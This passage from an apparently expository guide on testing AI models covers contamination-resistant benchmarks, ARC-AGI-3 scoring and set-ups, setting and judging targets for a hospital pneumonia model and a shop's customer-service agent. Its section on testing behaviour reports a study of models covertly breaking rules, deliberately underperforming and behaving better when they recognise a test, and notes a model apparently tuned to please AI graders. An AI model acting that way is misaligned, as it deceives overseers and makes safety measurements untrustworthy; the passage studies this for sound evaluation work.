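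A second substitute is a test set that the tester keeps private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that public sets lose their value because most come from internet sources, which developers train on, and because developers can also choose training data that suits a popular test's format. But the paper is mainly about the risks of private tests. The companies that run them may also do business with the developers whose models they rank, and outsiders can't check the questions. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because anyone who tests a model through a developer's online service has to send the questions to that service. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps one set of puzzles for testing models this way and a more closely guarded set for its competition.

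The other substitutes are changing the details of a familiar problem, placing the model in a new environment, and lengthening or disrupting a task.

### Changing the details of familiar problems

If a model has memorised a problem, it should do worse when the numbers are changed. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* using GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, produced 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models. Most models did better on the original 100 problems than on typical variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

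Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on maths problems with an added clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered every model's score, by more than 65% for the worst affected. They suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

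The paper highlights a gap of more than 12 percentage points between one model's best and worst scores across the 50 sets of variants, even though every set required the same reasoning, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score is 4 points, and 50 such scores would typically span about 18 points. The span would be narrower if some problems were much easier than others, but a 12-point gap would still be unsurprising.

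Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models, without treating 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change between the originals and the variants. With 20 models tested at the usual 5% level, about one would be expected to show such a change by chance. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the earlier team had reported no significant increase. Once the analysis accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Some models may therefore have struggled with the arithmetic rather than with the unfamiliar problem.

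The other 12 models may still have been affected, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably. Długosz and colleagues also didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops. They used only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

The broad claim that language models can't reason has not held up. In July 2026, OpenAI noted in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Testing models on new versions of problems is still useful. The main precaution is to change only the feature being tested, since a new version can easily be harder for some other reason.

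### New environments

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, consists of simple video games without instructions. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

The foundation can't compare its games with undisclosed training data, so it compares them with each other. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation made the 110 private games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them mostly different rules, so practising on the public games is of limited help.

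Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Official runs stop an agent that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that barely completes the first level within that limit and then gets stuck scores (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.3%.

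At launch in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%. Those models had therefore either failed almost every level or used far too many actions on the few they completed. The foundation states that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so an average person might not be able to complete every game.

Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results for the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only its own notes from one turn to the next, and for an adapted set-up, which also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses long conversations.

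| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the November results. Smaller systems also improved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent, built on an open model, that ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The competition uses different games and rules, so this score isn't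 directly comparable with those in the table.

### Why a target must name the set-up

In September, GPT-6 Astra would have missed an 80% target on the standard set-up but easily met it on the adapted one. OpenAI had already shown in July how much the set-up can matter. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

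The amount of reasoning the tester allows can also affect the score. On the standard set-up, ARC Prize measured 38.6% for GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Testing at maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions. On the adapted set-up, the model scored over 98% at both effort levels.

Some set-ups contain a lot of human problem-solving. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build set-ups around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the set-up and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that success on games the builders know does not carry over to games they don't. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

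The scoring rules deserve the same attention. Zeng and colleagues scored 99% on the public games by having the model write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. They ran one model on every game, then used another model to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. That is a reasonable way to build a product if the system can tell when it has done badly. But a customer-service agent can't retry a failed conversation with the same customer, so a score calculated this way would overstate how well it serves customers.

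An organisation that buys a model should usually test it with the set-up its users will have, including the same tools and memory. A common standard set-up is better for comparing models from different developers, since it gives them all the same help. In either case, the target should state the model version, set-up, reasoning effort, limits on time or actions, and rules for retries. It also needs a review date. In March, a target of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would have ruled out every leading model. By November, a model had a perfect score on the adapted set-up, so the test could no longer show whether its successor was better.

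### Testing behaviour as well as skill

A model that can do a task may still behave badly while doing it, for example by hiding that it has broken a rule. Training can reduce such behaviour in the situations it covers, but the developer also needs to know whether the improvement carries over to other situations.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested whether training against covert actions would still work in unfamiliar conditions. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI trained two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written principles against such actions before responding. The researchers then ran 26 tests covering more than 180 environments, using tasks chosen to be very different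 from those in training. Because OpenAI controlled this additional training, the researchers could say how the tests differed from it, even though the models' original training data was vast.

After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training changed behaviour well beyond the situations it had covered but didn't eliminate covert actions.

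The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and their written reasoning often mentioned the possibility. In experiments, raising this awareness reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they recognise a test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and recognises a share $q$ of them. If $r$ is the rate measured across all the tests, the rate in the tests it doesn't recognise is

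$$r_{\text{unrecognised}} = \frac{r}{1-q}$$

The measured rate of 0.4% would imply a rate of 0.8% in unrecognised tests if the model recognised half the tests, and 4% if it recognised 90%. Recognition could explain the whole improvement from the original 13% only if the model recognised about 97% of the tests, but even moderate recognition makes 0.4% too optimistic as an estimate for real use.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough estimate of $q$, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can also make tests more realistic and check whether the results change. Newer models still need this scrutiny. In November 2026, Mowshowitz warned that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measured rate, but it is a reason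 to have people read some of the conversations that an automatic grader has passed.

### A test plan for a customer-service agent

An organisation that uses a language model agent can avoid much of the uncertainty about training data by testing the agent under the organisation's normal conditions, changing one thing, and testing again. The difference between the results shows how much that change affects the agent, whether or not the training data contained something similar.

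A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle returns, refunds and changes of address. It can model its tests on τ-bench, a widely used simulation of customer service for an airline and a retailer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes each τ-bench task as having a simulated customer with a history and a goal, a database of orders and accounts, and rules the agent must follow. The shop writes 100 such tasks based on past conversations, with personal details removed. Using past conversations makes the tests harder to distinguish from real work. The agent passes a task if it follows the rules and leaves the database in the correct state.

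| Factor | Versions to test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary requests in English, one per conversation, with working tools | – |
| Wording | Many typing errors; long messages with irrelevant details; an angry tone | The customer's goal and the facts of the order |
| Language | Spanish; Vietnamese | The request, the shop's records and its rules |
| Visible tool failure | The system rejects 10% of tool calls; it rejects 30% | The request and the records |
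| Silent tool failure | One order record is out of date; one list of orders is incomplete | The request and the correct outcome |
| Task length | Three requests in a conversation; six requests | The kinds of request and their difficulty |

This makes 12 conditions and 1,200 conversations. Testing every combination of wording, language, tool condition and length would take 180 conditions and 18,000 conversations. The shop also has to run each task more than once, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs with changed inputs and deliberate tool faults. It notes that most earlier agent tests reported single runs under ideal conditions.

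For the wording tests, someone should check that each new message still asks for the same thing. If the rewritten messages also involve more items or more complicated refunds, a lower score won't show that the wording caused the problem. The larger numbers in the mathematics variants create a similar problem.

Language tests have another source of error, because the simulated customer is usually a language model too. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, uses a model from the Qwen family to play the customer. If that model writes confusing Vietnamese, the agent may fail on a request that a real customer would have expressed clearly. The shop should ask a fluent speaker to read the failed conversations before attributing the failures to the agent.

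The rejection rates for tools come from *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), which randomly rejects 10% or 30% of calls to imitate network and service failures. Suppose a typical request needs eight tool calls. At a rejection rate of 10%, at least one call will fail in 57% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁸). If the agent retries each rejected call once, only 8% of conversations will contain a call that fails twice. A large drop in success at this rate therefore suggests that the agent isn't retrying. At 30%, 53% of conversations will contain a call that fails twice, and the right response may be to tell the customer and pass the case to a person. The shop should decide beforehand whether that counts as a success. It should also include a few calls that work but return an error message, because an agent that retries such a refund may pay it twice.

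Silent failures are harder to handle because the agent gets no sign that the data is wrong. *Bench2Robust* (2026) compares the kinds of tool error that nine earlier tests cover. Several include incomplete or incorrect data, but none is listed as covering out-of-date data. A shop is likely to encounter out-of-date data, for example when a parcel has left the warehouse but the order record still shows it as unshipped. A test of this is fair only if the agent has a way to find the error, such as a separate delivery record, or can ask the customer.

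Longer conversations give the agent more chances to fail, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that length itself is a problem. If the agent handles 95% of single requests correctly and the requests are independent, it will handle all six correctly in about 74% of conversations (0.95⁶). If it does so in only 50%, something about the long conversation is making it worse, and the shop should check whether it forgets earlier details or confuses one order with another.

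Changing one factor at a time makes causes easier to find but can miss problems that appear only when factors combine. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested tool-using agents in 15,456 cases with one type of disruption each, and in a smaller selection of cases with several types. Agents that did well without disruptions often did much worse with them, especially when the disruption affected the information the tools returned. The effect of combined disruptions could not be predicted from the most damaging one alone.

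The shop should therefore add a few combinations that are likely in practice. A conversation with six requests and a 10% rejection rate is a sensible first choice, because longer conversations involve more tool calls that could be rejected. If many of its Vietnamese-speaking customers write on their phones, the shop might also test Vietnamese with typing errors. It should repeat the baseline alongside these tests and whenever the supplier changes the model or its settings. Otherwise, a drop from an old baseline could be due to the update rather than the test conditions.

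## Setting performance targets before the tests are run

The hospital has chosen its six tests, but it cannot judge whether a measured miss rate of 4% or 7% is acceptable until it has decided how many missed cases are too many. An organisation can base that decision on the performance of the people or system that the model replaces, how much harm it will tolerate, how serious missed cases are compared with false alarms, or how far performance may fall below its ordinary level. The hospital derives its 5% target from the harm it will tolerate and uses the other approaches to check that target.

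### Matching the people or system that the model replaces

If a model takes over work that people already do, an obvious target is for it to do the work at least as well as they do. Patients and staff can easily understand this target, and a model that meets it should leave patients no worse off on average.

A Swedish breast-screening trial shows how to make such a target precise. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them look for cancers. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within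 two years. The protocol specified that the AI-supported procedure would pass if the trial could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of the standard procedure.

The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. With a margin of 15% instead of 20%, the same result would have missed the target. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much harm to accept. At the rate without AI, a 20% margin allows about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

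The comparison also has to match how the organisation will use the model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard, but the interval for AI alone extended down to 0.93, or 7% fewer cancers. A clinic that planned to remove both radiologists would need to look at the result for AI alone.

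Good figures for human performance are often missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. Test conditions matter because a radiologist with unlimited time in a quiet room will probably miss fewer cases than at the end of a night shift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human test and how its conditions differed from the model's.

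Comparisons with existing models have a similar weakness. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that a loss of accuracy looks smaller when researchers compare their model with a poor one. Current performance may also be too low to use as a target. If radiologists miss 15% of pneumonias on portable images, a model that also misses 15% would match them and leave a serious problem in place.

### Deriving the 5% target from a tolerated amount of harm

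One way to set a target is to start from the harm the organisation is willing to accept. The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) tells departments to compare the severity and likelihood of each AI risk with a risk appetite set for the whole organisation. This ties the target to what happens to people, but somebody has to put a number on acceptable harm, which many boards would rather avoid.

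The hospital's board decides that at most one pneumonia case every ten days, or about 37 a year, may get past both the model and the second reader. If one in ten of those patients came to serious harm, there would be about four such patients a year. A board that finds this unacceptable should lower the tolerance before anyone calculates a target.

Let $t$ be the highest miss rate the hospital can permit. With 20 pneumonia cases a day, the model misses $20 \times t$ of them. The second reader catches 90% of those misses, so 10% get through. Setting the number that get through equal to the tolerance gives

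$$20 \times t \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

The left side is $2t$, so $t = 0.05$, or 5%. More generally, with $N$ cases a day, a second reader who catches a share $c$ of the misses, and a tolerance of $H$ uncaught cases a day,

$$t = \frac{H}{N(1-c)}$$

The table shows how the permitted miss rate changes when the tolerance stays at 0.1 cases a day.

| Pneumonia cases a day | Share of misses the second reader catches | Highest permitted miss rate |
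|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 80% | 1.25% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 100% |

The permitted miss rate halves if the reader catches 80% of the misses instead of 90%, or if a winter epidemic doubles the number of cases.

Relying on this formula alone is dangerous because, as the last row shows, a hospital that believed its second reader caught 99.5% of misses could accept a model that never flagged anything. The hospital therefore has to measure how many of the model's misses the reader catches. Many of the missed cases are probably faint pneumonias that people also find difficult, so a radiologist who catches 95% of all cases may catch far fewer of them. Readers may also look less carefully when they know the model has not flagged an image. The second reader needs a separate target of catching 90% of the model's misses, because the model's 5% miss limit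 is too lenient if the reader falls short.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

A limit on missed cases does not restrict false alarms. A model that flagged all 200 images every day would be useless, but it would meet the limit because it would miss no pneumonia.

Which type of error matters more depends on what the model is for. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, the Singapore central bank's review, gives the example of a bank that wants to detect as much fraud as possible. The bank should focus on the frauds its model misses, even if the model then flags more honest transactions. Another example, about hiring, comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. One employer may care most about not overlooking strong candidates,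 while another may want to filter out unqualified ones.

The hospital can compare the two errors by asking how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Call that number $k$. If the model misses a share $m$ of the 20 cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other 180 images, the daily cost, counted in false alarms, is

$$20mk + 180f$$

Suppose a hospital's model checks 200 images a day, 20 of which show disease. The hospital can set the model to miss 5% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of the other images, or to miss 2% and wrongly flag 25%. If a missed case is as bad as $k$ false alarms, the expected daily harm, measured in false alarms, is $k + 18$ at the first setting and $0.4k + 45$ at the second. These are equal when $k = 45$, so the second setting is better if a missed case is worse than 45 false alarms. In an epidemic with 40 cases and 160 other images a day, the second setting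 is better if a missed case is worse than 20 false alarms.

This makes the trade-off explicit, but a radiologist, a patient and a finance director may choose very different values for $k$. The calculation also only ranks the available settings, and even the best one may harm too many patients. The hospital therefore keeps the 5% limit on misses and also limits false alarms to 10% of images without pneumonia, or 18 a day. If no setting meets both limits, the hospital needs a better model or a stronger safeguard.

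### Limiting the drop from ordinary performance

A team could also require that the miss rate rise by no more than, say, one percentage point under difficult conditions. This target needs no human baseline or agreement about harm, and it separates the effect of the condition from the general quality of the model. But it is unsafe as the only target, because a model that performs poorly everywhere could meet it if its miss rate barely rises.

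| | Misses, fixed scanners | Misses, portable machines | Increase | Result under a one-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 5% | 2 points | Fails |
| Model B | 30% | 31% | 1 point | Passes |

Model B passes even though it misses about six times as many cases on portable images. Using a ratio does not solve the problem. Model A finds 95% of cases on portable images and 97% on the others, a ratio of 0.979, which is lower than Model B's 0.986. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the extreme case of an untrained model with random outputs, which scores a perfect 1 because its accuracy is the same on clean and damaged images.

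Researchers still use such ratios, sometimes for good reasons. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests models that find objects in images, uses one because a ratio does not depend on absolute performance and so allows comparisons across models and datasets. That helps when studying robustness, but a hospital's patients depend on absolute performance. *CHAOS* (2025), a test for models that read charts, tries to combine robustness and absolute performance in one score. When two models lose the same number of points, the one with lower ordinary accuracy gets the worse score. *VanillaBench* instead reports ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack separately, which makes it easier to see how much ordinary accuracy a developer has given up. In its comparison, models made resistant to attack were on average less accurate on ordinary images than standard models.

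A limit on how much performance may drop can also let it decline gradually. If the hospital compares each new version of the model only with the previous one, five updates could each pass while adding one percentage point to the miss rate, raising it from 5% to 10%.

The limit is useful alongside an absolute target. If the model missed 1% of cases on the fixed scanners and 4.5% on portable machines, it would meet the 5% target on both, but the difference would be a reason to find out what was going wrong.

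### Setting a target for each condition

The calculation so far gives one miss rate for the whole hospital. A model with an average miss rate of 4.9% can still miss half the cases on portable machines, so each important condition needs its own target. A buyer who compares only averages can also choose the wrong model. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that Salaudeen and colleagues found cases in which the model with the best average was the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

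Stressed conditions should normally have the same target as ordinary ones, because a missed pneumonia is no less harmful when the image came from a different machine. There is a case for a stricter target for portable machines, since many of the patients they image are very ill. *Medical AI Is Going Just Great*, a website about failures of medical AI, notes in its summary of 2018 work by Zech and colleagues that these patients are also more likely to have pneumonia. If a quarter of the 16 daily portable images showed pneumonia instead of a tenth, a 20% miss rate would mean 0.8 missed cases a day instead of 0.32.

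The model in that work could also detect from the image alone whether a portable machine had taken it. A model that used this cue as a shortcut might flag nearly every portable image. It would then meet a target for missed cases, and only a separate limit on false alarms for portable images would reveal the fault.

A looser target is defensible when a stronger safeguard makes up for it. If the model misses 5% of pneumonia cases and a reader catches 90% of those misses, 0.5% of cases go uncaught. If two radiologists read every moderately blurred image and together catch 95% of the model's misses, the model can miss 10% of cases and the same 0.5% go uncaught.

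Rarity is a weaker justification. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which concerns deliberate attacks on models, argues that it may not be worth giving up any accuracy on ordinary inputs if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm. The hospital's portable images meet neither condition. The hospital could allow a 10% miss rate on the estimated 1.6 portable cases a day and stay within its overall tolerance by holding the other 18.4 cases to about 4.6%. The total number of uncaught cases would not change, but the sickest patients would face more than twice the risk of the others.

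For some inputs, the best outcome is for the model not to answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that in some settings a model may refuse to classify very noisy inputs. The hospital's six tests therefore have the following targets.

| Test | Highest permitted miss rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanners | 5% | The hospital's tolerance and the second reader's performance |
| New scanner | 5% | The same kinds of patient and the same second reader |
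| Portable machines | 5% | A missed case is at least as dangerous |
| Mild blur | 5% | Staff have no reason to repeat the X-ray |
| Moderate blur | 10% | Two radiologists read these images, provided they catch 95% of the misses |
| Severe blur | None | A radiographer repeats the X-ray, so the test only records where the model breaks down |

The same reasoning applies to the online shop's customer-service agent. When the system rejects 30% of tool calls, the shop can reasonably accept fewer completed requests, as long as the agent passes the rest to a person, but it has no reason to accept more refunds to the wrong customer.

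### Writing down a complete target

"At most 5% missed" is an incomplete target, because people could later disagree about which patients, images or tests it covers. The hospital's full target for the portable machines has six parts.

| Part | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of pneumonia cases that the model does not flag at its normal setting |
| Population | All adult inpatients whose images two radiologists label as pneumonia without seeing the model's output |
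| Condition | Every routine bedside image from the portable machines, except those that staff repeat |
| Value | At most 5% |
| Confidence | The upper confidence bound, at 95% one-sided, is no higher than 5% |
| Date | The test ends on 31 March 2027, and the target expires a year later or when the supplier changes the model |

Excluding even a few cases after a test can change the result. Suppose the model misses 8 of 100 cases, and someone then decides that four of the missed images were too poor to count. The miss rate falls from 8% to 4.2% (4 of 96). The hospital may have a good reason to exclude poor images, but it has to define them before the test and apply the definition to every image, including those the model got right.

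*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similarly complete target for AI agents that do research. Before the test, the evaluator registers the task, model, tools, budget, baseline, rules for stopping and statistical analysis. The agent's work counts as a useful improvement only if

$$\mathrm{LCB}[\mu(A^*) - \mu(b)] \ge \delta_{\min}$$

Here $\mu(A^*)$ is the average score of what the agent produced, $\mu(b)$ is the baseline's average score, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest improvement that would be useful. LCB stands for lower confidence bound, the smallest improvement still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level. If the smallest useful gain is 5 points, a measured gain of 8 with a lower bound of 3 is not enough.

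### Who should set the target

The people accountable for the harm should decide how much of it is tolerable. In the hospital, that is the board, advised by radiologists and ward doctors. A statistician can then derive the target miss rate from that limit. The supplier should explain what the model can do but should not choose the target, because it has a commercial interest in an easy one.

In a 2024 review, Singapore's central bank found that most of the banks it examined set thresholds for acceptable performance, usually specific to each use of a model. Its paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, states that the thresholds need to be clearly defined and documented, and that developers should agree on them with the validators who check their work. The banks could use the same thresholds to check a model before launch, monitor it and assess changes to it.

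Agreement between the two groups prevents developers from setting their own pass mark. But both groups work for the bank and may want the model to launch, and the customers it will affect have no part in the agreement, which is another reason for a board to set the tolerance. Singapore's central bank later proposed guidelines that hold boards and senior management accountable and ask firms to set an AI risk appetite and thresholds, according to Waystone's *Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the central bank issued the final version in October 2026.

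### Why to fix the target before seeing results

The hospital's calculation uses only the number of cases, the second reader's record on the fixed scanners and the board's tolerance, all of which are available before the new tests are run. Setting the target after the tests would tempt the team to loosen it, because people who have spent months on a model and see a 7% miss rate can easily find reasons why 8% would be acceptable. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes adjusting thresholds after seeing outcomes as a source of selection bias.

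Letting a team choose which result to report can be as damaging as letting it choose the target value. Suppose a model's true miss rate is 8%, and a team tests it on 100 cases. The measured miss rate will be 5% or lower about 18% of the time by chance. If the team can test five separate samples of that size and report the best result, the chance rises to 63%.

Developers have the incentive and the opportunity to report only the tests that favour their models. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe that some of the largest AI developers say very little in recent reports about why they chose particular tests or whether they ran others. The researchers compare this with medicine, where incentives led drug developers to hide evidence of side effects and of drugs that did not work. Many countries now require researchers to register plans for clinical trials in advance, which is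 known as preregistration.

Public preregistration of AI tests is very rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 635 AI benchmarks and found no preregistration link for any of them, though some teams may have registered plans privately or in places the search did not cover. The study also found that when several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than its 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. This leaves plenty of room to pick a favourable score after the tests are run.

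Well-documented cases of an AI team lowering its target after seeing the results are hard to find. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't notice a change to an unpublished target.

There is better evidence of a different problem, that a model can meet a target without getting better at the real task. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation found evidence that a model had trained on material from its puzzles, which could raise its score whether or not the developer meant it to. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, warns about this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Fixing the target early does not prevent this, so the hospital also has to check the model's performance in real use.

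Some researchers have found ways to make early commitments credible. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its criteria before taking any measurements, along with a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The researchers also wrote down what they would conclude if a criterion was not met. When the first three all failed, they reported the failures and redesigned the next stage accordingly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further by registering a full protocol in March 2026 and applying it only to models released later, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit those models. The hospital can do the same by fixing its target for the supplier's next version before that version arrives.

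### Revising a bad target openly

Some targets turn out to be wrong. The hospital might discover that its second reader catches only 80% of the model's misses, which would make the 5% target too lenient. Or it might find that its two radiologists disagree about so many portable images that even an excellent model could not reliably meet the target when scored against their labels. Preregistration does not prevent such mistakes. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* notes that preregistration cannot guarantee that a study measures the right thing, although it helps researchers notice when they drift from their original aim.

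A target that everyone knows to be wrong is not worth keeping. Carro and colleagues describe a good plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and want teams to record and justify each change. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) gives an example. One of the experiment's 15 runs kept failing, so before the fifth and final attempt the researchers wrote down that another failure would count as missing data. When that attempt failed too, they treated the run as missing, even though this removed the largest of their five test subjects from the main comparison.

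Disclosure can't fully repair a late change. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 after its system had evaluated the models. The paper reports that the underlying results had not changed, but also that the researchers had looked at outcomes before making the correction, contrary to their plan. A correction of that size can halve a percentage. Readers who know about it can check the reasoning, but they have lost the protection of the original plan.

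The hospital has different rules for tightening and loosening a target. If the second reader catches only 80% of misses, the stricter 2.5% target takes effect immediately, because waiting would expose patients to more risk than the board agreed to. To loosen a target, the board needs a reason that would have been just as valid if the model had passed. The original target and the result against it stay on record, and the model has to meet the new target on images not yet used to test it.

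## Judging whether a target has been met

In the hospital's tests on its three kinds of machine, the model missed 30 of 1,000 pneumonia cases on the fixed scanners (3%), 16 of 400 on the new scanner (4%) and 44 of 400 on the portable machines (11%). The first two miss rates are below the 5% limit that the hospital derived from the harm it will tolerate. But a low miss rate can be due to luck, so the hospital has to work out which true miss rates could plausibly have produced each result.

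### Three verdicts

Besides the upper confidence bound, the hospital needs a lower bound, the lowest miss rate still compatible with the result. The hospital has shown that the model meets the target if the upper bound is no higher than 5%, and that it misses the target if the lower bound is above 5%. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

| Test | Misses | Measured rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
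|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanners | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 2.2% | 4.05% | Met |
| New scanner | 16 of 400 | 4% | 2.5% | 6.0% | Not settled |
| Portable machines | 44 of 400 | 11% | 8.5% | 13.9% | Missed |

These bounds come from the exact binomial method, also known as the Clopper–Pearson method. For $x$ misses in $n$ cases, the upper bound $p_U$ is the miss rate at which $x$ or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

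$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The lower bound is the true miss rate at which $x$ or more misses would occur 5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) gives the upper bound and BETA.INV(0.05, x, n−x+1) gives the lower bound.

The same method shows how strong the evidence from each result is. If the model's true miss rate were 5%, it would miss 30 or fewer of 1,000 cases in about 0.1% of tests, and it would miss 44 or more of 400 in about one test in a million. But it would miss 16 or fewer of 400 in about 21% of tests, so the new scanner's result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

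An unsettled result is neither a pass nor evidence of a fault, so radiologists continue to read every image from the new scanner without the model while the hospital collects more cases. The portable result is a shortfall and requires a mitigation plan.

Many teams use a simpler calculation based on the normal distribution, adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such methods work for tests with thousands of items but not for much smaller ones. Suppose a model misses 2 of 100 cases. The simpler calculation gives an upper bound of 4.3%, which would meet the target, but the exact bound of 6.2% would not. If the model misses none, the simpler calculation gives an upper bound of zero, however few cases were tested.

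### Showing that a serious failure is rare

For some failures, a limit of 5% is far too high. The online shop might require its agent to pay fewer than 1% of refunds to the wrong customer. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at 299 tests:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

So 299 refunds without a wrong payment show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number for pass-fail tests in industry. For other limits, dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of failure-free tests needed, which is 60 for a limit of 5% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

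Agents whose failure rate is within the limit often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 refunds without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

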